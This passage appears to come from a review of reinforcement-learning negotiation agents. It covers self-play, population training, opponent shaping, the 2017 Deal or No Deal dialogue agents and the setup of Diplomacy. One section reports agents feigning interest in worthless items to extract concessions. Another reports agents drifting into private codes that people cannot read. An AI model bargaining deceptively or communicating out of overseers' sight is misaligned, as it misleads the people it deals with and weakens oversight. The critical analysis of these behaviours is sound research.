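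Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same network design against several kinds of opponent. Two players split three divisible goods. The learner values the goods at 1, 2 and 3 points and its opponent values them at 3, 2 and 1, so either would score 6 by taking everything. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 4. If 20 rounds pass without a deal, the learner loses a point. The learner uses one network to decide whether to accept an offer and another to make counter-offers. Both are actor-critic networks, in which one part chooses actions and another learns to estimate the expected reward.

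The simplest opponents concede on a timetable, whatever the learner does. In round t they ask for a fraction

1 − (t/20)^(1/c)

of their maximum, so an opponent with a small c holds out until late and one with a large c gives way early. The best reply is to wait, unless delay is expensive. If each round multiplies the learner's payoff by d, the best round to accept is −1/(c ln d), or the deadline if that comes sooner. With c = 1 and d = 0.9, this falls between rounds 9 and 10. The trained network came close to the best moment when bad timing was costly and strayed further when it wasn't. It tended to accept a little early, since waiting one round too many could lose the whole deal. When it made the offers, with no cost of delay, the two best versions averaged about 5 of the possible 6 points against an opponent that conceded at a steady rate.

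Chang then used tit-for-tat opponents, which answer concessions with concessions. One version measured concessions only by its own values. Against it, the learner took all of the second and third goods, a split worth 5 points to the learner and 3 to the opponent. A second version estimated the learner's values from the learner's offers and tried to make offers the learner would find attractive. Against this version, each side got about 4 points. Chang calls the first result exploitation and the second cooperation. The learner was maximising its own points both times, so the more even split came from how the second opponent was built.

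Chang trained an offering network and an accepting network against each other in self-play, with payoffs shrinking by 5% per round. At first the accepting network accepted almost any offer. Around the 1,600th training epoch it began to let negotiations fail, both rewards dropped to −1, and the offering network then started to offer more. Chang calls the refusals a non-credible (empty) threat. The result resembles that of the simple learners in the previous section, whose proposers stopped making low offers before responders had learned to accept them. It is suggestive at most, because Chang used a single pair of valuations throughout and left a tournament against unfamiliar agents to future work.

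### Changing the reward

A designer can also change what the agent is trained to maximise, as Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) did in *Prosocial or Selfish?* for agents negotiating contracts with six possible clauses. Each side has its own private values for the clauses, with the positive ones adding up to 12 points and the negative ones to −12. An offer states which clauses to include, and an agent accepts by repeating the offer it has just received. The talks fail if neither side has accepted after 30 offers. The network chooses only how many clauses to change in the other side's offer. A fixed rule then changes the ones that help the agent most, so some of each agent's self-interest is hand-written.

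The selfish reward is the agent's own score, as a fraction of the 12-point maximum. The prosocial reward is the same score, but only if the deal is Pareto-optimal and leaves both sides above zero; the agent loses 0.5 for any other deal. Under either reward, the agent also loses 0.5 if the two sides fail to agree. The term "prosocial" overstates how much this reward favors the partner, since the agent earns nothing extra when its partner does better than the minimum.

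The pairs learned together for 500,000 games. Two prosocial agents agreed 96% of the time and scored 0.65 and 0.66. Two selfish agents agreed 88% of the time and scored 0.54 and 0.69, although they had the same reward and shared the same network weights. The network received a label for the seat it was playing, which was enough for it to learn to concede more in one seat than in the other.

The selfish agents did much worse with an agent they had not trained with. Sunder and colleagues paired two selfish agents, one trained with a selfish partner and the other with a prosocial partner. The two agreed in only 59% of negotiations and scored 0.48 and 0.42. When at least one agent in a pair was prosocial, the pair agreed in 90% or more of negotiations, but a prosocial agent always scored lower than a selfish opponent. Against the toughest selfish opponent, for example, the most generous agent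 scored 0.44 and its opponent scored 0.75.

The team also built a mixed agent that picks one of the four trained policies at each turn, and trained it to maximize the sum of both sides' scores. The researchers had 38 colleagues play three games against each of the five agents, for 114 games per agent.

| Agent | Practised with | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Person's score | Agent ahead | Person ahead |
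|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% | 21% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 61% | 21% |
| Mixed | All four agents | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 47% | 45% |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 40% | 52% |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 37% | 51% |

The percentages in the last two columns correspond to whole numbers of games only if they exclude failed negotiations and each agent played between 94 and 103 games instead of 114. If so, the first selfish agent finished ahead in 50 of 101 games, which is about half, not two thirds. Its average score was only slightly higher than the prosocial agents', and with about a hundred games each, that difference could easily be chance. Selfish training lowered the human opponents' scores by much more.

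The payment scheme probably made participants more willing to refuse deals than they would have been if paid by the point. They were told to maximise their scores, but they earned a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so a person who was about to finish behind lost no reward by refusing.

Sunder and colleagues argue that the mixed agent emulates human behaviour, because it and its human opponents beat each other about equally often. That is weak evidence, since two quite different strategies can win equally often. The agent went through its policies in the same order whichever trained agent it faced, starting with a selfish one and turning generous later. This looks more like a fixed schedule of concessions than a response to its opponent.

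### Practice with more partners

An obvious remedy for an agent that has overfitted to one partner is to train it with several. In *Training a Negotiating Agent through Self-Play*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jurševskis (2022) tested this with ten student-built negotiators that the agent had not encountered before. Self-play here meant training against a separate network with the same structure, which learned at the same time.

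| Training partners | Agent's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of scripted agents | 0.671 | 0.764 |
| One self-play partner | 0.704 | 0.242 |
| Two self-play partners | 0.743 | 0.425 |
| Five self-play partners | 0.691 | 0.273 |
| Scripted agents and self-play | 0.734 | 0.445 |

With one self-play partner, the agent became a hard bargainer. It agreed in 81.2% of its test negotiations, against 98.8% for the agent that had practised with scripted opponents, but it scored more per deal (about 0.87 against 0.68, dividing each average by the agreement rate), so its average over all negotiations was still slightly higher. The difference between the overall averages is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, but the drop in the opponents' scores is not. Adding a second partner made the agent bargain less hard and raised both sides' scores, while further partners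 lowered the agent's score again. Jurševskis kept the total amount of training fixed, so with five partners each one got less practice, and the result doesn't show that large pools are bad in themselves.

Training against tougher opponents can also make an agent worse. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, trained a network on randomly generated negotiations and found that it did well against four simple scripted opponents. Renting then added agents from a 2022 negotiation competition to both training and testing, and the network's scores fell against every opponent, including the original four. The network saw only a summary of past offers, so it probably couldn't tell the opponents apart well enough to treat them differently. Renting also notes that competition agents often play a game of chicken, in which each side holds out, hoping the other gives way before the deadline.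 To learn this, a network has to make a long run of apparently pointless offers before it gets any reward, and random exploration rarely produces such a run.

### Policy-space response oracles

Researchers can build up the pool of partners systematically. The best-known method is called policy-space response oracles, where an "oracle" is a procedure that trains a best response.

1. Give each player a pool that holds one policy, such as random play.
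2. Play the policies in the two pools against each other and record the average scores in a table.
3. Apply a rule to the table that says how often each policy should serve as a practice partner. The result is called a mixture.
4. For each player, train a new policy that earns as much as possible against the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and go back to step 2.

In plain self-play, an agent may forget how to handle a partner it no longer meets. This method keeps old partners available, and the rule in step 3 sets how much weight they get.

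The demand game from the previous section shows what this method can do. Suppose each pool starts with a policy that demands every number from 0 to 10 equally often. The best responses are to demand 5 or 6, which each earn about 2.7 points on average. Suppose both players learn to demand 6, so they never reach a deal with each other. If the next mixture is half random play and half demands of 6, the best response is to demand 4, and each pool now contains both 4 and 6. A policy trained against a partner that demands 4 or 6 equally often should demand 4, which always earns 4 points, while demanding 6 earns 3 on average. The resulting policy gets a deal with either type of partner, but two copies of it claim only 8 of the 10 points.

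Li and colleagues proposed using the Nash bargaining solution as the rule in step 3. Their program searches for the mixture that maximises the logarithm of the Nash product. If the mixture can assign weights to pairs of policies, every local maximum of this function is also a global maximum, so the program can reach it through a series of small improvements. In the demand game, it would use the pairs 6/4 and 4/6 half the time each, which gives each player an average of 5 points and a product of 25, compared with 24 for always using 6/4.

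They tested the rule on Colored Trails, a game in which two proposers compete to trade coloured chips with one responder. The Nash rule got closer than any other rule they tried to the Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Rules based on the Nash product took five of the top six places. The test doesn't show how the agents would do with partners from outside the pool.

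### The agents that met people

The test with people used Deal or No Deal, and none of the five agents tested had trained with the Nash mixture. In the population-based agents, policies use tree search, which tries out possible continuations before choosing a move. The search estimates the partner's private values and which policy from the pool the partner is following. In two of the agents, Coop and Fair, it rated each continuation by the Nash product, which is the product of both sides' points. Coop had trained against an even mixture of the pool. Fair's mixture also spread the weight widely, but under the condition that no player would gain by ignoring its assigned policy.

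Li and colleagues trained more than a hundred agents, played them against each other and picked five. Coop, Fair and two competitive agents came from the same population-based method. The fifth was the best agent from ordinary self-play, which used neither a pool nor search. Each of the 129 participants played one game against each agent and earned 10 cents per point.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With people | People's score | Average of agent and person |
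|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 4.97 | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.04 | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Coop | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 6.52 | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93 points, and Fair was the only agent whose games with people came near that average across both players. The self-play agent scored highest among the agents, but its 95% confidence interval, 5.93 to 7.06, overlaps widely with Fair's, 5.44 to 6.49. The difference in people's scores is much clearer. They earned 7.39 points against Fair and 5.86 against the self-play agent, and the confidence intervals for those scores don't overlap. The contract study showed the same pattern, with an uncertain advantage for the tougher agent and a fairly clear loss for the people facing it.

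The self-play agent also did far better with people than with a copy of itself. Two copies were slow to concede and wasted much of the surplus, but people conceded often enough for the agent to profit. A low self-play score therefore doesn't always predict a low score with people.

The name "Fair" is also slightly misleading. The researchers chose this agent because it kept scores close in games against other agents, but with people it had the widest score gap of the five. It was the most generous agent in the study, averaging 1.41 points less than the people it played.

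The experiment doesn't isolate what made Coop and Fair better partners. A population was not enough, since both competitive agents also came from populations and produced lower joint scores than plain self-play. The Nash product is a plausible cause, but the researchers also extracted the final player from the pool differently. Coop and Fair used the last search-based best response, while the competitive agents drew on the final mixture of policies.

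Excluding games that hit the two-minute limit, agents and people reached agreement in 96.2% of their games, compared with 99.8% for pairs of people. The limit ended 15.2% of games between agents and people and 6.3% of games between people. The agents waited about ten seconds before each move to seem less mechanical, so this delay, rather than hard bargaining, may explain some of the extra timeouts.

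### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, the agent instead treats its partner as another learner and favors actions that will teach the partner something useful. The first such method, LOLA, simulates one learning step by the partner and takes that step into account when computing the agent's own update.

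Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the idea to a small change in the training signal. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the player could expect in that situation. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the agent's and the partner's advantages at step t, and let G be the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting less. The agent then trains on

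A₁(t) + βγ × G × A₂(t),

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. If things have gone well for the agent, G is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, G is negative and the same actions become less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this produces something close to tit-for-tat.

For their negotiation test, Duque and colleagues changed the rules a good deal. The players know each other's values and name their claims simultaneously, each between 0 and 5. A player with claim p and value v for an item receives

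p × v / max(5, p + q),

where q is the other player's claim. There is no way for the talks to fail. Take two items, each worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. If both players claim 5 of everything, each gets 3.0. If both claim only 1 of the item they care less about, each gets about 4.3. A player who claims everything from a restrained partner gets about 4.7 and leaves the partner about 2.7. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

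Ordinary learners claimed everything and did poorly with each other. Learners trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate, so ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents began by claiming everything but gradually became more restrained with each other, and an opponent that always claimed everything could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-player apple-harvesting game. Later papers apply it to investment policies (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026) and to language models (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025).

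But the altered negotiation game has one obvious cooperative outcome, so it leaves out the hardest part of bargaining, choosing among several. Duque and colleagues also prove that their extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, which is desirable for stable play. But every exact split in the demand game is an equilibrium, so the term would not push two agents that had settled on 7 and 3 towards 5 and 5.

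### Agents with different standards of fairness

Stastny and colleagues studied that choice directly in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between two options. If both pick the first, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both pick the second, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. The first option has the higher total, the second is more equal, and a fair coin toss between them, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5, has the highest Nash product. The best outcome therefore depends on which of these three reasonable standards is used.

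Researchers trained one group of agents to follow a chosen standard and to punish partners who departed from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairing agents from separate runs lowered their results a little when both followed the same standard and a lot when they followed different ones. In a more complex bargaining game, also about coins, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner. Agents trained with LOLA, which has no built-in standard, settled on different efficient outcomes in different runs of the simpler bargaining game, and then failed when paired with agents from other runs.

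The proposed fix gives each agent a list of acceptable standards. If an agent detects that its partner is following another standard on the list, it picks a standard again at random instead of punishing the partner. Pairs of such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. The method requires each agent to know the other's payoffs, which real negotiators usually hide.

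An agent that accepts either standard can also be exploited, because it ends up with whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the simple game, a flexible first player gets 2 points instead of 4 when its partner will only play the second option. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation, and they don't think norm-adaptive policies remove it.

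Li and colleagues' agents show the same trade-off when the self-play agent meets Coop. The first number in each cell is the row agent's average score.

| | Self-play | Coop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 and 4.85 | 7.05 and 5.63 |
| Coop | 5.63 and 7.05 | 6.67 and 6.67 |

Choosing between Coop and the stubborn self-play agent is a game of chicken, since the better choice against either one is the other. Training with a population and searching for a high Nash product made Coop an agent that rarely misses a possible deal, but a developer who expects to meet agents like it would do better by deploying the self-play agent. On these averages, the two do equally well when about a third of the agents they meet are stubborn. Above that share Coop does better, so the better choice depends on what other developers have deployed, which an agent cannot learn from its own training pool.

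## Dialogue agents that imitate people and are then trained for reward

An agent that negotiates in English has to learn both the language and a strategy, and records of human negotiations contain examples of both. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues used such records to train a network that imitates people, then trained a copy of it to score points by negotiating with the original. The copy easily outscored the original, but it scored lower than the original when negotiating with people, because many of them preferred no deal to the one it offered. Later researchers looked for the cause by changing the wording, the practice partner and the reward.

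### Imitation, practice and look-ahead

The imitator was a small recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The researchers trained it on 5,282 of the 5,808 human dialogues and kept the other 526 for testing. It learned to predict both players' words, although it saw only one player's values.

The imitator wrote fluent messages, but 76% of those it sent to a copy of itself appeared word for word in the training data. It also accepted offers too readily, partly because there are few ways to word an acceptance and many ways to word a counter-offer. Agreeing is therefore often the most probable reply, even when haggling would get a better result.

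For reinforcement learning, Lewis and colleagues made two copies of the imitator. They froze one to serve as a model of a human negotiator, which limited how far the other copy's language could drift from human usage. The other copy held 4,086 practice conversations with the frozen one. After each conversation, the training program compared the learner's score with its average so far. It made every word the learner had written more likely if the score was above average and less likely if it was below, with the largest changes near the end of the conversation. This assigns credit imprecisely, since a greeting gets some of the reward for a well-judged demand.

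The agents can also look ahead using dialogue rollouts. Before each message, the network generates ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' words, and averages the agent's final scores. The agent sends the candidate with the highest average. Rollouts don't change the network's weights, so they work with both the agent trained only to imitate people and the one also trained for reward. The simulated replies still come from a network trained on the same human dialogues.

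### Results with the human model and with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on new combinations of items and values, first against the imitator and then against paid online workers. The agent's score comes first in each pair. Failed negotiations count as zero except in the last column.

| Agent | Score against imitator | Agreement | Score against people | Agreement | Points per deal with people |
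|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Imitator with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Reward-trained with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

Reward training raised the agent's score and agreement rate against an agent trained only to imitate people, but it lowered both with human partners, whether or not the agent used rollouts. The agent that scored highest with people, at 5.2 points, was not trained with reinforcement learning.

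The reward-trained agent with rollouts outscored its human opponents, 4.6 to 4.2, but people negotiating with each other averaged 6.0 points each. The agent averaged 8.0 points per completed deal, so it would have needed to close 65% of its negotiations to match the imitator with rollouts. Lewis and colleagues state in the paper that reward-trained agents outperform imitators in negotiations with people, which is true only of completed deals. In their announcement of the work, they wrote that their best agent matched human negotiators because it got the better deal about as often as the worse one, but this compares the agent with opponents who were also scoring poorly.

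The reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitator usually gave in, while people often walked away, even though they got fewer points by doing so. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difference to the data. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a network that imitates them rarely refuses a bad deal. In one of the paper's examples, the imitator accepts a deal that gives the other side 8 points and itself none. The people who walked away in the 2017 test probably weren't objecting to bargaining with a machine, because the researchers had told them that their partners were human and few seemed to notice otherwise.

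Some agents also began a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues these words usually came at the end, and partners rarely argued after them, so a model of those dialogues would predict that the counter-offer would succeed.

### Feigned interest in worthless items

The 2017 paper is also known for its claim that the agents learned to deceive. In its example, an agent and a person divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats are worth anything to the agent. The agent first asks for both the hats and the books. When the person refuses, it offers to give up the books and keep just the hats. The person accepts, and the agent scores 10 points to the person's 6.

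Nobody programmed this tactic, and an agent can find it without a theory of other minds. If people in the recorded dialogues accept more often after the other side has given something up, simulated conversations that open with a broad demand will end in higher scores, and an agent using rollouts will choose that opening. Reinforcement learning can produce the same opening because it makes all the words that came before a high score more likely. Imitation alone would produce such misleading demands less often, since the workers who wrote the dialogues were generally honest.

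How far this counts as deception is debatable. In the printed example, the agent makes a large opening demand but never says that it values the books. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases but don't give a count or compare the agents with people, who also ask for things they don't need. Still, the example shows that rewarding an agent for points can favour misleading offers if the reward doesn't penalise them.

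### Language drift

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes language drift as the gradual loss of grammar and meaning when agents train only to complete a task. In Deal or No Deal, the reward depends on the final division, not on the English. If two copies of an agent change together, a string of words can come to mean whatever response it reliably gets from the other copy.

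Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces part of one such exchange, in which an agent repeats "to me" over and over. Some of the output was probably a workable code. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three items, with the rest for the partner. The researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and the work continued, although newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down out of fear. Kahn adds that agents which learn mainly by reinforcement and have to cooperate with one another might well develop private codes again.

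Drift is a linguistic version of the private conventions that cross-play exposes. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) explains that a speaker and a listener who learn at the same time can adapt to each other in ways that no person would follow. Freezing the partner prevents this, but the learner can still find odd messages that happen to work on the frozen model. Lewis and colleagues therefore also mixed in imitation updates. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues trained word-by-word agents against a frozen partner without these updates, and three sentences made up 81.6% of what one agent wrote.

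One way to limit drift is to reward sentences to which a language model assigns high probability. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested this in a translation game and found that it reduced drift somewhat but didn't preserve meaning, so agents could still use sentences that looked like English to mean something else. Lu and colleagues instead copied the agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's output, repeating the cycle many times. This reduced drift and improved task scores in a signalling game and a translation game, but they did not test it on bargaining.

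### Separating strategy from wording

Garbled English might also explain why people refused to deal. He et al. tested this by splitting the agent into three parts. A parser uses simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a dialogue act, such as a proposal or an insistence on the previous offer. A manager chooses the next act from fewer than ten types. A generator then finds a suitable sentence in the human dialogues and fills in the price or the items. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so the agent can bargain harder without producing garbled sentences.

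They used Deal or No Deal and a new set of 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over goods listed on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. The practice partner was again a frozen imitator, and training lasted 5,000 dialogues. Online workers then negotiated with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable person. These are the results for Deal or No Deal, with failures counted as zero:

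| Agent | Rating | Agent's score | Person's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% |
| Imitator, words | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% |
| Imitator, acts | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Trained for points, words | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Trained for points, acts | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Imitator, acts, with rules | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 72% |

Working with acts kept the language usable, as the higher rating shows, but people still refused most deals, so bad English was not the main reason. In the Craigslist task, the act-based agent closed only 22% of its negotiations, all at its own target price. The reward included a penalty of 1 for failing to agree, but a penalty has little effect on training when the practice partner nearly always gives in. He and colleagues report that their imitator often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

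The last agent in the table, which imitates people's choice of act but fills in the offer with hand-written rules, worked better. It estimates what the partner wants, and in a disagreement it gives up the item it values least relative to the partner. These small concessions were enough to give it nearly twice the agreement rate of the act-based agent trained for points.

The team also tried rewarding agents for a small gap between the two sides' scores. In Deal or No Deal, the word-based agent trained this way reached a deal with people 79% of the time, and the two sides averaged 5.7 and 5.9 points, slightly more than pairs of people averaged. But in the Craigslist task, the same kind of agent reached less equal prices than the agent trained only to imitate people.

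*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) separated strategy from wording without hand-written dialogue acts. Its network sorts messages into 50 groups for each pool of items, according to how the conversation continues, so different wordings of the same offer tend to fall into one group. Reinforcement learning then changes only the choice of group. The agent repeated a message in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% when reward training changed the whole network.

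Yarats and Lewis also tested agents in 1,415 dialogues with people. Reward training raised their agent's score from 5.42 to 6.26, while rollouts without reward training raised it to 7.45, above the 6.64 that people scored with each other. Reward training even raised the score of an agent of the older design, from 5.30 to 6.01, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 results. The comparison is incomplete because the reported results omit agreement rates and the opponents' scores.

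### Retraining the practice partner

If the human model is too agreeable, a natural step is to improve it where the learner is taking advantage of it. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, call the learner Alice and the practice partner Bob. Both begin as imitators and exchange dialogue acts. After a round of practice, the program gives each negotiation a score,

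s = the minimum, over Alice's moves, of log p(move | conversation so far),

where p is the probability that Bob's network assigns to the move. A low s means that Alice did something Bob had rarely or never seen. An expert takes over Bob's side in the 500 negotiations with the lowest scores and plays them to the end. Bob retrains on the enlarged data, and Alice goes on practising for points. If Alice has learned to badger, Bob should now learn how an expert answers badgering.

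The "expert" in the experiment was an imitator trained on the full set of human dialogues rather than a person, while Alice and Bob started from a deliberately poor subset with little variety. Kwon and colleagues estimate that 50 people could supply 500 annotations in about ten minutes, but they left human annotation for later work. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model of human dialogue can learn from a better one, but it can't show whether annotation by people would correct the agreeableness that both models learned from the same dialogues.

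In simulation, the method gave Alice a larger lead over her opponent than a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning did. It also led to agreement and to Pareto-optimal deals more often than reinforcement learning alone. Some gains were small. For example, the two sides reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for reinforcement learning alone and 6% for the mixture. The agents ranked in the same order when 101 people negotiated with every agent. The agents and the simulated expert generally finished behind the people, which suggests that people bargain harder than the recorded dialogues indicate.

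Sending the expert the most surprising negotiations helped mainly when the starting data were poor. When Alice and Bob started with more varied dialogues, sending random negotiations worked better. Kwon and colleagues also added a bonus for Pareto-optimal deals to Alice's reward, without any annotation. Agreement rose, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell, possibly because an all-or-nothing bonus gives the learner little guidance.

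### Changing the reward and the partner's personality

Chawla and colleagues compared a change of reward with a change of partner in one experiment. Their reward comes from a model of fairness in economics:

U = own points − a × max(0, partner's lead) − b × max(0, own lead).

The "selfish" agents have a = b = 0, so their reward depends only on their own points. The "fair" agents have a = b = 0.75. Once a fair agent is ahead, taking one more point directly from its partner widens the gap by two and changes its reward by 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5. The reward doesn't always favour the most equal deal. In the earlier pool of a book, a hat and three balls, a fair player A gets a reward of 7 for the 10/6 split but only 5.25 for the 6/7 split.

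Agents of each kind practised with one of three frozen partners: the imitator, a selfish agent or a fair agent. The selfish and fair partners had already trained against the imitator. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and scored zero, so the learner could now end up with nothing against a stubborn partner. After about 16,000 practice conversations, each of the six agents negotiated with nearly 100 people.

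| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Practice with a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failures. When a partner won't give way, the best reply is to give way as long as some points remain, and this agent learned to do so. It also found deals that suited both sides. In one example, the person valued only the book and the agent valued mainly the ball, and they agreed on a deal worth 10 points to the person and 7 to the agent.

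The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the new training helps an agent score more points. The differences in people's scores and in failed negotiations are clearer. People were also more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. The partner had little effect on how often the fair agents' negotiations failed, probably because their reward already discouraged one-sided demands.

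Training against the selfish partner produced a selfish agent that got on better with people than training against the imitator did, even though the imitator was more like a person. With the selfish partner, the agent experienced losing deals by being stubborn. Practising with a selfish partner didn't have this effect in the contract study by Sunder and colleagues, where people refused about a quarter of deals with either selfish agent. This may be because both agents in that study learned at the same time, so the partner could also learn to yield.

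Chawla and colleagues suggest that training with a variety of partners would be best for an agent meant only to maximize its points. They tried this, but training became unstable when the partner changed. They suspect that Deal or No Deal conversations are too short for an agent to infer what sort of partner it has.

### Effects of the small models

All the agents so far in this section used small networks trained on a few thousand dialogues. Some of their faults reflect these limits: they relied on stock replies, contradicted themselves within a sentence and offered items that weren't in the pool. Better language models should make such errors rarer.

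The stubbornness came from the training method. It persisted when He and colleagues moved reinforcement learning from words to acts, and it varied with the practice partner when Chawla and colleagues kept the network the same. Training a larger network for points against an equally agreeable partner would reward insistence in the same way, and the network might learn to insist more effectively. The method is also a cause of drift, since a reward for the final division does nothing to preserve English, although a large model may drift at a different rate. Counter-offers that begin with "deal" are harder to classify. Yarats and Lewis found them only in agents that used rollouts, so the search for reward probably contributed to what looks like a language error. Other researchers have since repeated the game with a large language model, which removes most of the purely linguistic faults.

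### Fair offers without human dialogues

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, left out human negotiation records. They used a different task, in which an agent sells a used car. The seller can't go below $12,500 and the buyer can't go above $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. The agent aims for the egalitarian bargaining solution, the deal that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. Here that is the midpoint, $13,000.

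At each turn GPT-3.5, a large language model, generates five possible offers. A separate network estimates how well each offer will turn out, a tree search uses these estimates to choose one, and GPT-3.5 puts it into words. The separate network learned by self-play, with no human model as a partner. GPT-3.5 still introduces human habits because it learned from human text, and it tends to generate round figures, as people do.

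The reward is the smaller of the two gains if the agent gets at least its fair share, and minus that amount if it gets less. Ignoring a small allowance for the disagreement point, the seller's reward is 500 at a price of $13,000, 300 at $13,200 and −300 at $12,800. Oddly, the formula as printed penalizes the seller more for a price just below the midpoint than for giving almost everything away. The reward is −490 at $12,990 but only −10 at $12,510.

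The new agent made 100 simulated sales to GPT-4, a stronger language model, and the two sides' gains differed by about $120 on average. The gap was $360 when the agent did not use the search, and $570 when GPT-4 played both sides. Thirty people then bargained with the new agent and with GPT-4. The average gap was $300 for the new agent and $610 for GPT-4, whose average price of $12,702 left most of the surplus to the buyer. People rated the two similarly for negotiating skill and human-likeness.

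These averages exclude conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable deal, which Shea and Yu treat as irrational or as a misunderstanding. Such walkaways were the main way the 2017 agents failed. Only conversations with the GPT-4 seller were excluded for this reason, which counts in the new method's favour, but the study is too small to show that people would rarely walk away from an agent that uses it.

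The agent also concedes a lot on its last turn to avoid losing a deal. It accepts any offer above $12,600, or proposes that price itself. A buyer who knew this rule and the number of turns could hold out and take about $900 of the $1,000 surplus. Shea and Yu acknowledge that an opponent might exploit their agent, but their tests didn't include one trained to do so.

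## Diplomacy agents trained with and without human games

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which nearly everything depends on alliances. Researchers have trained agents to play it using human games, self-play from scratch, or a mixture of the two, and several of these agents have played with people. Few other games of this size allow such a direct comparison of the training methods.

### How the game works

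Each player starts with three or four military units and the same number of supply centres, which are marked provinces on the map. There are 34 centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. On every turn, the players write an order for each of their units to hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or carry an army across water. They then reveal all the orders at once. A unit needs support to dislodge another, and players may support each other's units. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) calls cooperation almost essential for victory, even though only one player can win.

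In the full game, players talk in private before they write their orders, and nothing binds them to what they say. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to make proposals with their moves. To show interest in an alliance, for example, a player might support a neighbour's unit that is in no danger.

Many games end in a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres:

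score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

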